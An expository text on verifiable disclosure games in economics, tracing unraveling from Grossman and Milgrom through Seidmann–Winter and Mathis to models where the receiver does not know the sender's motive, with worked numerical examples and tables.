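# When the receiver does not know which way the sender is biased: why silence cannot be read

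## How silence is read when the sender's aim is known (1980–1990)

In a disclosure game, a sender has information that a receiver needs for a decision. The sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists use this model to study sellers describing their goods, managers reporting to shareholders and lawyers choosing which documents to show a judge. Its best-known result, from 1980 and 1981, is that withholding information usually gains the sender nothing. The receiver assumes that whatever is missing would have hurt the sender's case, so a sender who foresees this may as well disclose everything. To reason this way, the receiver has to know what the sender wants. Buyers can guess which facts a seller would rather hide because they know that sellers want high prices. If the receiver does not know the sender's aim, silence may hide either good or bad news. Economists have studied since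 the 1990s how much of the result still holds in that case.

The original question was whether consumers need a law that forces sellers to disclose what they know, in addition to the law against lying. Grossman (1981) asked it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The paper generalized a finding by Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, about company takeovers, in which the law may require a bidder to state why it is buying shares. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made essentially the same argument about a salesman and a buyer, and was more explicit about what the buyer may believe.

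### The game and its equilibrium

Take a product whose quality t, the state, is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. Both parties know the odds, but only the sender learns t. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, which can be any number. The receiver wants a to match t and has the payoff −(a − t)². For any a, the expected loss is the variance of t plus the squared distance between a and the mean of t, so the receiver does best by setting a equal to the mean of t given their beliefs after reading the message. The sender's payoff is a. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) use this version in their survey of the field, *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, and suggest thinking of an employer who sets a wage equal to a worker's productivity, or of a stock market that prices a firm at its true value.

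Messages in this game are verifiable, so they can be vague or incomplete but never false. Grossman models a message as a set of states that has to include the true one. A seller with quality 4 can prove "exactly 4", or state "2 or 4" or "at least 3", but cannot state "5" or "at most 3". The seller can also say nothing, which amounts to naming all five qualities. Silence is the only message that a seller of any quality can send, because it rules nothing out. Grossman excluded lies partly because of fraud law and partly because a seller can guarantee any claim that is cheap to check after the sale, so buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as no claim.

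The sender's type is everything the sender knows privately, which here is just the quality. All five types want the highest possible estimate. If messages proved nothing, each type would claim to be a 5 and the receiver would learn nothing, so information can reach the receiver only through proof.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Milgrom pointed out that this requirement is too weak here. Suppose the receiver answers 3 to every message and the sender never says anything. The sender cannot gain by speaking, and the receiver, who hears only silence, cannot improve on 3. Yet this receiver would also answer 3 to a proof that quality is 5, even though the proof shows that 3 is wrong. Milgrom therefore used a stricter notion, sequential equilibrium, in which the receiver must form a belief after every possible message, including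 unexpected ones, and act on that belief.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) defines a closely related notion, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, by four conditions. The sender chooses the best message available in the true state. The receiver chooses the best action given their belief. That belief follows from the prior odds and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. After any message, expected or not, the belief gives no weight to states in which the sender could not have sent it. Because of this last condition, even an unexpected proof of quality 5 changes the receiver's belief. But all five types can stay silent, so the conditions allow the receiver to attribute an unexpected silence to any of them.

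### Unraveling with five qualities

Suppose that all five types stay silent. The receiver learns nothing and estimates 3. A seller of quality 5 can do better by proving it, so this cannot be an equilibrium. If only the other four types stay silent, the receiver estimates 2.5, and a seller of quality 4 does better by proving it. The same reasoning applies to quality 3 and then to quality 2, which leaves only the lowest type silent.

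| Qualities that stay silent | Estimate after silence | What the best of them gets by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call this chain of reasoning unraveling. Each row is a way the game could settle, not a round of play. Every row except the last fails because someone in the silent group would choose to speak.

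The table covers only silence, but a seller might try another vague message, such as "2 or 4". Milgrom's proof covers all such messages. Let e(t) be the receiver's equilibrium estimate for a seller of quality t. Every seller can prove the exact quality, so e(t) is at least t. But a receiver who applies Bayes' rule is right on average, so the average of e(t) over all the states equals the average of t. In the example, the five estimates must add up to 15, and they are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which already add up to 15. If one estimate were above the true quality, another would have to be below it, and that seller would prove the exact quality instead. So e(t) = t for every quality, and the equilibrium is fully revealing, meaning that the receiver always learns the state.

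To show that such an equilibrium exists, we can use the freedom over beliefs and let the receiver attribute every message to the lowest quality it allows, so that "2 or 4" counts as 2 and silence counts as 1. A seller of quality 4 then wants a message that excludes everything below 4, such as "at least 4", which the receiver correctly takes to mean exactly 4. Grossman's example is a box that may hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who reads "at least six" on the label should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty.

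Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In general, a skeptical inference attributes a vague message to the type, among those able to send it, that would gain least from being identified. The receiver has to make this inference. If silence led to an estimate above 1, a seller of quality 1 would stay silent and get more than 1, which the proof rules out. The estimate after silence is therefore exactly 1 in every equilibrium of the example, even one in which nobody is ever silent.

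Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, so full disclosure is impossible. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the unreported pieces is better than the worst reported one.

### How much the sender must be able to prove

Grossman and Milgrom make the strong assumption that the sender can prove any true statement. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, looked for conditions under which parties who can make certifiable statements before playing a game reveal all their private information. Their result holds even if each type can prove only that it is at least as good as it actually is. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, explains this kind of evidence with cash. Someone with $20 can prove they have at least $10 by putting $10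 on the table, but they can never prove that they have no more money in another pocket.

In the five-quality example, a seller of quality 3 could now prove only "at least 1", "at least 2" or "at least 3". Almost the same proof applies. Whatever the receiver believes after "at least 3", the estimate cannot fall below 3, so e(t) is still at least t. Because the average estimate must equal the average quality, e(t) must equal t for every type. The seller cannot prove that its quality is no higher than 3, but does not need to, because nobody suspects a seller of hiding good news. Ben-Porath and colleagues state that, in this setting, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if and only if every type can prove a statement that rules out all lower types.

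Evidence that could prove only "at most" statements would be no use to this seller. A seller of quality 5 could prove nothing, and a seller of quality 1 could copy any message that a better seller might send. Sellers of all five qualities could then stay silent, with the receiver estimating quality at 3 and attributing any other message to quality 1. The evidence therefore has to support claims in the direction the sender wants to move the estimate.

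### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem fails when disclosure is costly, so Grossman warned readers to treat with "extreme caution" his conclusion that a law compelling disclosure adds nothing when disclosure is free. The theorem also requires the receiver to know that the sender is informed. Milgrom noted that the buyer in the model can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and suggested relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify.

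Two well-known models each drop one of these assumptions. In Verrecchia (1983), disclosure is costly, so a sender only slightly better than the silent group stays silent to avoid the cost. If disclosure costs 0.75, qualities 1 and 2 can both remain silent at an estimate of 1.5, because quality 2 would keep only 1.25 after paying to disclose. In Dye (1985), the sender sometimes has no evidence, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one without evidence. If half of all senders have no evidence, qualities 1 and 2 stay silent and the receiver estimates about 2.6.

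*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows, in a model that contains both of these as special cases, that a cost does not always stop unraveling. The same is true in the small example. If the receiver reads silence as quality 1, a seller of quality 2 will pay the 0.75 to disclose and keep 1.25, so every quality is revealed. When some sellers do stay silent, in either model, silence is still bad news, and the receiver's estimate falls below 3, the average of all five qualities. That estimate is less precise, but the receiver still knows in which direction to correct.

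For full revelation to be the only equilibrium, the receiver's choices must also respond to small changes in belief. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of an employer who can only hire or reject applicants at a fixed wage. If the wage is 2.5 and average quality is 3, the employer is willing to hire applicants who prove nothing, so the best applicant gains nothing by proving more. The fully revealing equilibrium still exists, but it is no longer the only one.

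Grossman stressed that buyers can interpret silence without past experience of the seller, by asking which sellers would profit from saying nothing. This makes the argument powerful for new products and one-time dealings, but it also makes the argument depend on buyers knowing what the seller finds profitable. In the example, the receiver knows this completely. A sender's bias is the action the sender would like best minus the action the receiver would like best in the same state. The seller's bias is positive, since the seller wants a higher estimate than the truth warrants, and the receiver knows this. Seidmann and Winter later worked out conditions for senders whose bias changes with the state, but their receiver also knows what the sender wants in each state.

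### The same silence with the motive reversed

The five qualities, the equal odds and the rule against lying stay the same, but the sender is now an owner whose property a tax assessor has to value. The assessor, like the buyer, wants the estimate to be accurate. The owner wants it as low as possible, so the bias is negative.

If all five types stay silent, the assessor estimates 3, and the owner of quality 1 gains by proving its quality. The silent group then averages 3.5, so the owner of quality 2 gains by doing the same. The average rises to 4 and then to 4.5 as qualities 2 and 3 leave, and once quality 4 leaves too, only quality 5 is silent. The proof by averages also works in reverse. No owner has to accept an estimate above the truth, so none can get one below it. Mathis (2008) shows in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* that a fully revealing equilibrium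 exists if each type can prove that its value is no lower than it really is, when the sender wants more than the receiver would choose, or no higher, when the sender wants less. The owner wants a low estimate, so it needs evidence such as "at most 2" rather than "at least 2".

The assessor follows the same rule as the buyer, attributing a vague message to the type that gains least from the truth being known. That type has the lowest quality the message allows if the sender wants a high estimate, and the highest if the sender wants a low one. Owners want a low estimate, so the assessor must assume that silence means quality 5 to get them to disclose. If the assessor assumed quality 1, as the buyer does, no owner would disclose, because no owner can hope for a better estimate than 1.

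## Senders whose aim changes with the facts (1997–2008)

The seller in the first example wants a high estimate and the property owner wants a low one, whatever the facts are. Other senders' aims depend on the facts. A doctor may favor less surgery than a mildly ill patient would choose, but more than a severely ill patient would. A patient who knows this may still not know how to interpret the doctor's silence, because the direction of the doctor's bias depends on how ill the patient is. In *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, Seidmann and Winter (1997) worked out conditions under which senders like this still disclose everything.

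In their model, the state t lies between 0 and 1, and the sender and receiver each have an ideal action in every state. Koessler (2007), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, sets out the model's assumptions. Both ideal actions rise with t, but they can rise at different rates, so the gap between them, the bias, can change in size and even in sign. The further an action is above or below a side's ideal, the less that side likes it. The sender can always prove the exact state and may also be able to prove vaguer true statements.

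The easiest case is a bias that never changes. If the seller in the five-quality example wants an estimate 0.4 above the truth instead of the highest possible, a seller of quality 2 wants 2.4 and would not want to pass for a 5. Disclosure still unravels, because the best member of any silent group wants an estimate above the truth. Seidmann and Winter's conditions cover all the preferences in Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, the standard game in which messages prove nothing. Mathis notes that without proof, such a sender reveals everything only if no type would gain by passing for another.

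### What the receiver must be able to believe

A buyer can attribute a seller's silence to quality 1. When the bias depends on the state, it is harder to see which belief would discourage silence. Seidmann and Winter's answer is the worst-case inference. Take any set of states that some message can prove. A state l is a worst-case inference for that set if no sender in the set gains when the receiver acts as though the state were l. Write R(t) for the receiver's ideal action in state t and u(a, t) for the sender's payoff from action a. Then l has to satisfy

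u(R(t), t) ≥ u(R(l), t) for every t in the set.

The state l must lie between the lowest and highest states in the set but need not belong to it. For example, a receiver who has seen proof that the state is 0 or 1, and thinks the two equally likely, will compromise, perhaps by choosing the action ideal for 0.5. If l belongs to the set, it is a worst-case type.

When the sender can prove every exact state, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if every provable set has a worst-case inference. If some provable set has none, then however the receiver responds to a message proving that set, in at least one state in the set the sender does better by sending the message than by revealing the state. Full revelation therefore cannot be an equilibrium. If every provable set has a worst-case inference, the receiver can answer each vaguer message with the worst-case inference for the set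 it proves. The sender then gains nothing by being vague, so always proving the exact state is an equilibrium.

When the state has no lower limit, the receiver has no worst state to infer from silence. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, consider this case with a sender who always wants a higher action. Whatever estimate the receiver forms after silence, a sender whose state is just below it gains by staying silent. Full revelation therefore fails even though the receiver knows what the sender wants.

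The receiver can deter silence by drawing a worst-case inference from it. But silence can still occur in other equilibria, where the receiver interprets it differently and is right to, given what senders actually do. So when the sender's bias changes sign with the facts, full revelation can be an equilibrium without being the only one.

### Outward bias: the doctor and the patient

A sender has an outward bias if they want lower actions than the receiver in low states and higher actions in high states. Mathis's example is a doctor who diagnoses a patient before the patient authorizes surgery. Both want more intrusive surgery for a worse condition, but the doctor wants less surgery than the patient does when the patient is relatively healthy, and more when the patient is sicker.

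In a numerical example, severity is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The patient wants surgery whose extent matches the severity. The doctor prefers extents of 0, 1.2, 3, 4.8 and 6 respectively, so the two agree only at severity 3. The table shows how far the surgery ends up from the doctor's ideal.

| Severity | Doctor's ideal | Distance if the doctor proves the severity | Distance if the patient reads silence as 3 | Distance if the patient reads silence as 5 |
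|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The skeptical inference from silence here is the moderate one, severity 3, because no doctor then gains by staying silent. Whether a doctor wants more or less surgery than the truth would bring, silence moves the amount in the opposite direction. If the patient assumes the most severe condition, as the tax assessor would, a doctor whose patient has severity 4 stays silent and gets almost exactly what they want. Assuming severity 1 fails in the same way, because a doctor whose patient has severity 2 then stays silent.

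Full revelation is also the only equilibrium outcome. Suppose doctors facing two or more severities send the same message. The patient's estimate then lies strictly between the lowest and highest of those severities. If the highest is 4 or 5, the doctor facing it wants more surgery than the truth would bring but is getting less, and so proves the severity. If the highest is 3 or below, the doctor facing the lowest severity wants less surgery than the truth would bring but is getting more, and so proves it too. Any shared message therefore gives at least one doctor a reason to deviate. Seidmann and Winter's uniqueness theorem covers a bias that never changes sign and a bias that changes sign once, from negative to positive.

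The patient therefore needs to know only the severity at which doctor and patient agree, and that the doctor leans away from it on both sides. The patient does not need to know which way a particular silent doctor leans.

### Inward bias: silence that suits every sender

A sender with an inward bias wants higher actions than the receiver in low states and lower actions in high states. One example is a manager who prefers a steady share price. The firm's true value t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, investors price the firm at their estimate of t, and the manager's ideal price is 0.375 + 0.25t. The manager wants a price of 0.375 for the worst firm and 0.625 for the best, and agrees with investors when t is 0.5. The manager must either prove t exactly or stay silent.

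Full disclosure is an equilibrium if investors read silence as 0. If the manager proves t, the price is 0.75 × |t − 0.5| away from the manager's ideal. If the manager stays silent, the distance is 0.375 + 0.25t, which is never smaller. The manager of the best firm has an ideal price of 0.625, but still prefers 1 to 0 because 1 is closer to that ideal. By symmetry, full disclosure is also an equilibrium if investors read silence as 1.

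But total silence is also an equilibrium. If nobody discloses, investors price every firm at 0.5. The price is then 0.25 × |t − 0.5| away from the manager's ideal, a third of the distance under disclosure. Every manager prefers silence except the one whose firm is worth exactly 0.5, who is indifferent. If losses equal the squared distance, silence cuts the manager's expected loss to a ninth of its level under disclosure. The investors' expected loss rises from zero to 1/12, the variance of t.

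There are also equilibria in between. In one, managers disclose only when t is between about 0.06 and 0.72, and investors value silent firms at 0.72. Managers of the very best and very worst firms stay silent because 0.72 is closer than the truth to what they want investors to believe. One in six silent firms is actually worth less than 0.06. In a mirror-image equilibrium, investors value silent firms at 0.28.

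Total silence requires every type of sender to like the receiver's uninformed action at least as much as the action that proof would bring. In the example, this holds only because the manager and investors agree at exactly 0.5, the average value. If the manager's ideal is 0.3525 + 0.25t, they agree at 0.47 instead. In the equilibrium closest to total silence, managers with t between about 0.40 and 0.51 then disclose, and nearly nine in ten managers still say nothing. Hummel and colleagues find that total silence is an equilibrium only in special cases, while partial silence is common.

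They also give a condition for when it can occur, for senders whose payoff in each state depends only on the distance from their ideal. They call a sender conservative if, in some range of states, the sender would rather have the action on which the two sides agree in some other state than the action that proof would bring. If the sender is conservative, an equilibrium with some silence can exist. If there is no such range, full revelation is the only outcome. When both ideal actions are straight lines that cross once, the sender is conservative if the sender's line rises less than half as steeply as the receiver's. The manager's slope of 0.25 is well below that limit. A manager whose ideal was 0.2 + 0.6t would also have an inward bias, but would disclose everything in every equilibrium, because each type would prefer the truth to being priced at 0.5. An inward bias therefore allows silence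 only if it is strong enough.

Hummel and colleagues point out an odd consequence of this condition. If the two sides disagree in every state, full revelation is the only equilibrium. Silence is possible only if they agree in some state, because senders on both sides of that state can then settle on the action that suits it.

We also can't expect the two sides to settle on the revealing equilibrium together. Any sender who stays silent in equilibrium could have proved the state, so silence must be at least as good for that sender. Hummel and colleagues show that the sender strictly prefers any equilibrium with some silence to full revelation, while the receiver prefers full revelation. In Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk game, by contrast, both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium before the sender learns the state. The existence of a fully revealing equilibrium is therefore weak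 grounds for predicting that an inward-biased sender will disclose.

The same gap between existence and uniqueness appears in markets where senders gain nothing by proving what they know. In an example in *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024), a buyer can show a monopolist how much they value a good before the monopolist sets a price. A buyer who proves the exact value pays that amount and gains nothing. If the monopolist reads every vague message as the highest value it allows, no buyer gains by being vague, so a fully revealing equilibrium exists. But suppose that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, production is free and all buyers stay silent. The monopolist then charges 0.5, and a buyer who values the good at 0.8 gains 0.3. Ali and colleagues study senders who never strictly gain by fully revealing their type. If every message has a worst-case type and some continuity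 conditions hold, equilibria of the disclosure game can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that could result from some scheme for releasing the sender's information, from full disclosure to none.

### Single crossing and the limits of skepticism

Investors could find a worst-case inference for the manager's silence because the manager's ideal price rises with t, though slowly. Seidmann and Winter's general requirement, called single crossing, is that if a sender in one state likes the higher of two actions at least as much as the lower, then a sender in any higher state strictly prefers the higher one. Under their other assumptions, this guarantees that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. A sender whose ideal rises with the state and whose losses are the same above and below the ideal always meets the condition.

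Even then, the worst-case inference may not be obvious. Hummel and colleagues give a method for finding it. They start with the sender who disagrees most with the receiver, and keep only the receiver's possible actions that would leave this sender no better off than the truth. Among the states in which those actions are ideal for the receiver, they again find the sender who disagrees most, and they repeat this until one action remains. In Koessler's example, the receiver wants 5t and the sender wants 1 + t, so the two agree at t = 0.25. The two disagree most at t = 1, where the sender wants 2 and the receiver wants 5. That sender gains from any action below 5, so only 5 remains, and the receiver must read silence as t = 1. No other sender gains from that reading. For instance, a sender with t = 0 wants 1, and would rather reveal the truth and get 0 than stay silent and get 5.

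Koessler notes that this game also has a partially revealing equilibrium when t is uniform. Suppose that the sender can prove "at most 0.5" as well as the exact state. Every sender with t up to 0.5 can then send that message, which leads the receiver to estimate 0.25 and choose 1.25. These senders want something between 1 and 1.5, so all but the one at 0.25 strictly prefer sending the message to proving the exact state. Senders with t above 0.5 cannot send it, so they prove the exact state.

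Suppose again that the state t lies between 0 and 1 and the receiver wants t, but the sender's ideal is 1 − t. This sender also has an inward bias and agrees with the receiver at 0.5, but that ideal falls as the state rises. A sender in state 0 wants 1 and gains from any answer above 0. A sender in state 1 wants 0 and gains from any answer below 1. Whatever the receiver does after silence, at least one of these two senders prefers silence to proof. Silence therefore has no worst-case inference, and full revelation is impossible. If the sender can only prove t or stay silent, total silence is the only equilibrium outcome. The receiver then chooses 0.5, which is half as far from the sender's ideal as t is.

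Here the receiver knows the sender's aims completely, but this does not help when two types of sender each want to be mistaken for the other. *Secrecy, Two-Sided Bias and the Value of Evidence* (Giovannoni and Seidmann, 2007) made this the general test for full revelation. Mathis describes the paper's setting as one with finitely many types, a receiver whose ideal action rises strictly with the state, single-peaked payoffs and a sender who can prove any true statement. In that setting, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if no two types would each gain by passing for the other.

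Such a pair prevents full revelation. Suppose that the low-state sender and the high-state sender each prefer the other's action. Both can prove that the state is one of these two, and the receiver must respond to that message with one of the two actions or something in between. Because payoffs have a single peak, the low-state sender gains from every response except the low action, and the high-state sender gains from every response except the high one. At least one of them therefore sends the vague message. Proving the other half of the theorem also requires ruling out longer loops, in which one type would pass for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, show that these loops cannot occur when payoffs are single-peaked and no two types would imitate each other, and that Seidmann and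 Winter's conditions imply both properties. Their own test, a graph of who would imitate whom, covers more general cases.

More evidence can make full revelation harder, because the receiver needs a worst-case inference for every set of states the sender can prove. Suppose the sender's ideal is 0.15 − 0.5t, which matches the receiver's only at t = 0.1. If the sender can only prove t or stay silent, the receiver can get every sender to disclose by reading silence as 1. Now suppose the sender can also prove "at most 0.2" when that is true. A sender in state 0 wants 0.15 and gains from any answer above 0, up to 0.2. A sender in state 0.2 wants 0.05 and gains from an answer of 0. No answer deters both, so full revelation is no longer an equilibrium.

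Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, studies a receiver choosing between two alternatives when Giovannoni and Seidmann's condition fails. Miura finds a best and a worst equilibrium for the receiver, and shows that any expected payoff between the two is also possible. The sender can always hide some unfavorable facts, but cannot hide everything if the two sides' interests conflict often enough.

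### Senders who can prove only part of what they know

In Giovannoni and Seidmann's model, the sender can prove anything true. Seidmann and Winter assume that the sender can always prove the exact state. Mathis asked what full revelation requires when the sender can prove less.

His Proposition 1 gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. As before, every provable set must have a worst-case inference. In addition, every type must have a message that proves a set for which that type is the worst-case type. A type therefore has to separate itself only from the types that would gain by being mistaken for it.

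If both conditions hold, each type sends its own message and the receiver believes it. Other types may be able to send the same message, but none of them wants the action it would bring. The receiver makes a worst-case inference from any unused message, so no type gains by sending one. Conversely, if some type's message did not meet the second condition, another type could gain by sending it, and full revelation would not be an equilibrium. The messages must differ because the receiver could not otherwise tell the types apart.

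Mathis uses the second condition to explain why full revelation fails in several earlier models. In Fishman and Hagerty's 1990 model, the sender sees several signals, each high or low, and can show only one. With three signals there are eight types but six messages, so some types must send the same message. In Shin's 1994 models, a better-informed sender can prove everything a less informed sender can, so it can pass for the less informed one, and does so when its extra information is unfavorable.

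A receiver can sometimes solve this problem by asking for a particular kind of evidence. In Mathis's example, a seller wants to know how much a buyer can afford. The buyer can post a bond equal to the budget they report, which they cannot do if they overstate it. Similarly, when a creditor claims to have received a bad check, a court can ask for the bank's notice that the check bounced and draw a conclusion unfavorable to the creditor if the notice is missing.

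The seller needs "at least" evidence, and the property owner needs "at most" evidence. Theorem 1 extends this rule to an outward bias that changes sign once, without requiring the sender's ideal action to rise with the state. The doctor, who sometimes wants more than the patient and sometimes less, needs both kinds of evidence. When the patient's severity is 1, the doctor must be able to rule out severity 2, because a doctor whose patient has severity 2 would gain by making it seem like 1. When the severity is 5, the doctor must be able to rule out severity 4.

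In a related model by Lanzi and Mathis, only one kind of evidence is available. An adviser reporting on a project can leave out favorable facts but cannot exaggerate them. The adviser and the receiver disagree only when the facts are middling. A fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if the adviser is more eager than the receiver to go ahead.

Theorem 2 needs stronger conditions because it guarantees that every equilibrium is fully revealing. If the seller who wants an estimate 0.4 above the true quality can prove only "at least" statements, full revelation is an equilibrium, since the buyer can read "at least 2" as 2. But in another equilibrium, sellers of quality 1 and 2 both stay silent and the buyer estimates 1.5. A seller of quality 2 wants 2.4 and could prove "at least 2", but the buyer would read that unexpected message as 5, which is further from 2.4 than 1.5 is. The buyer's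 belief is consistent with the evidence, and no seller of higher quality would gain by sending the message. A seller with a modest bias can therefore stay silent to avoid an estimate that is too high.

To exclude such cases, each type must be able to prove a set containing, apart from itself, only types it would like to pass for. Any answer the receiver could give is then at least as good for the sender as the answer it would give if it knew the truth. For each state, Mathis finds the action on the far side of the sender's ideal that the sender likes exactly as much as the receiver's answer to the truth. If losses are the same on both sides of the ideal, this action equals twice the sender's ideal minus the receiver's. For quality 2 it is 2.8, so the proof must exclude everything below 2 and everything from 2.8 upward. If qualities are whole numbers, only proof of "exactly 2" does this. The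 original seller wants the highest estimate possible, so there is no such action and "at least" statements were enough. In a state where the sender and receiver agree, Theorem 2 requires proof of the exact state.

Mathis's Theorem 3 extends the existence result to an inward bias and to a bias that changes sign several times. It uses the same strong evidence and requires that no two types who share a message each want to be taken for the other. Mathis illustrates it with a receiver who wants t and a sender who wants α + βt, where t is between 0 and 1. The bias is inward when α is positive and α + β is below 1. In this case, the correct condition for full revelation to be possible is that β is at least 0, not at least −1 as Mathis states.

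One example shows the error. Let the sender's ideal be 0.75 − 0.5t, so that β is −0.5 and the two sides agree at 0.5. In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.4. In state 0.6 the sender wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.4. Each would gain by passing for the other. The same happens whenever the sender's ideal falls as the state rises, because two senders in states equally far above and below the point of agreement then each have an ideal on the other's side of it. Silence also has no worst-case inference in this example, since a sender in state 0 gains from every answer above 0 and a sender in state 1 gains from every answer below 1. Full revelation is therefore impossible even if the sender can prove every exact state. If β is 0 or more, a sender in a higher state never has a lower ideal, and no two senders would both gain by passing for each other.

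The next table applies these results to four senders who agree with the receiver when the state is 0.5. The state is uniformly distributed, and each sender can either prove its exact value or stay silent.

| Sender's ideal action | Direction of bias | Readings of silence that deter it | Is full revelation the only outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5t − 0.25 | Outward | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 + 0.6t | Inward | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Yes |
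| 0.375 + 0.25t | Inward | 0 or 1 | No |
| 1 − t | Inward | None | No, it is impossible |

No single reading of silence deters all the senders who can be deterred. If the receiver reads silence as 0.5, the outward-biased sender discloses, but the manager whose ideal is 0.375 + 0.25t can say nothing. Reading silence as 0 deters that manager, but the outward-biased sender in state 0.2 then prefers to stay silent, because he wants 0.05, which is closer to 0 than to 0.2.

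## The first models with an unknown motive (2003–2007)

In every example so far, the receiver knows what the sender wants in each state. Now suppose a homeowner can show an appraiser documents about a house. The appraiser wants an accurate value but does not know whether the owner wants a high value because they are selling the house or a low one because they are disputing a tax bill. If the appraiser reads silence as the lowest possible value, every seller discloses, but owners disputing a tax bill stay silent. If the appraiser reads it as the highest, the reverse happens.

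*Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* (Wolinsky, 2003) studies a sender with two possible motives like these. *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective* (Einhorn, 2007) applies the problem to companies, whose investors may not know what a manager hopes to achieve by disclosing. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) gives the everyday example of a buyer who cannot tell which brand of washing machine earns the salesman more.

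### Two motives, one silence

The value of the house, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As before, the loss of the receiver (the appraiser) is the squared error, so the best estimate is the expected value of t. With probability p the owner is a seller, who wants the estimate as high as possible. With probability q = 1 − p the owner is a taxpayer, who wants it as low as possible. Only the owner knows the motive, which does not depend on the value. The owner either proves t exactly or stays silent.

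Let m be the estimate after silence. A seller proves the value if it is above m and stays silent if it is below. A taxpayer does the opposite. Silence therefore comes from two groups:

- sellers with values below m, who make up pm of all owners and whose average value is m/2;
- taxpayers with values above m, who make up q(1 − m) of all owners and whose average value is (1 + m)/2.

In equilibrium, m has to be the average value of the two groups together. The sellers are on average m/2 below m, and the taxpayers are on average (1 − m)/2 above it. The two groups balance when

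pm × m/2 = q(1 − m) × (1 − m)/2.

This simplifies to pm² = q(1 − m)². Taking square roots of both sides and solving for m gives

m = √q / (√p + √q).

This is the only solution between 0 and 1, so the game has a single equilibrium outcome. Adding the two groups gives the probability of silence:

pm + q(1 − m) = √(pq).

The appraiser makes no error when the owner proves the value. When a seller is silent, the value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to m, so the average squared error is m²/3. For a silent taxpayer it is (1 − m)²/3. Over all owners, the expected squared error is

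pm³/3 + q(1 − m)³/3 = pq / (3(√p + √q)²).

An appraiser who never learned anything would estimate 0.5 every time and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The last column of the table compares the equilibrium with that case.

| Probability that the owner is a seller (p) | Estimate after silence (m) | Probability of silence | Expected squared error | Error as a share of 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
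| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0188 | 22.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0028 | 3.3% |

When the two motives are equally likely, the appraiser learns nothing about the house's value from an owner's silence. Half of all owners are silent at any value, because sellers stay silent when the value is below 0.5 and taxpayers do when it is above. Economists' usual advice to treat silence as bad news does not help, because a low value is bad news for a seller, a high value is bad news for a taxpayer, and the appraiser does not know which kind of owner is silent.

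This is called bidirectional pooling, because senders with opposite motives and opposite evidence both stay silent. A sender's type now combines a state and a motive. The seller of a worthless house and a taxpayer with the most valuable house would each like to be mistaken for the other. As with the sender who wanted 1 − t, this means the receiver has no worst-case inference to draw from silence. Full revelation is impossible for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

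### Why a small doubt leaves so much undisclosed

If the appraiser were certain that the owner was a seller, every owner would disclose. With a 1% chance that the owner is a taxpayer, about a tenth of owners stay silent. When this chance, q, is small, the probability of silence is close to √q, so a tenfold drop in q, as between the second and third rows of the table, makes silence only about three times rarer. To get silence down to 1%, the appraiser would have to be 99.99% sure that the owner was a seller.

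To see where the square root comes from, suppose the appraiser starts by reading silence as 0. All sellers then disclose, and only taxpayers are silent. Their houses are worth 0.5 on average, so the appraiser has to raise the estimate. Once it is above 0, sellers whose houses are worth less than the estimate also prefer silence. These sellers lower the average, but only slightly at first, because there are few of them and their values are close to the estimate.

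At an estimate of 0.05, for example, silent sellers make up about 5% of all owners and are on average 0.025 below the estimate. Silent taxpayers make up just under 1% but are on average 0.475 above it. If we multiply each group's size by its average distance from the estimate, the taxpayers' product is almost four times the sellers', so the estimate has to rise further. The sellers' product grows with the square of the estimate, because a higher estimate both adds silent sellers and leaves them further below it on average. The two products are equal at an estimate of about 0.09.

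By then, most of the silence comes from sellers. The probability that a silent owner is a taxpayer is exactly m, or about 9% with a 1% doubt. Silence is therefore evidence about the motive as well as the value. It raises the probability of a taxpayer from 1% to about 9% because taxpayers are silent about 91% of the time and sellers only 9%.

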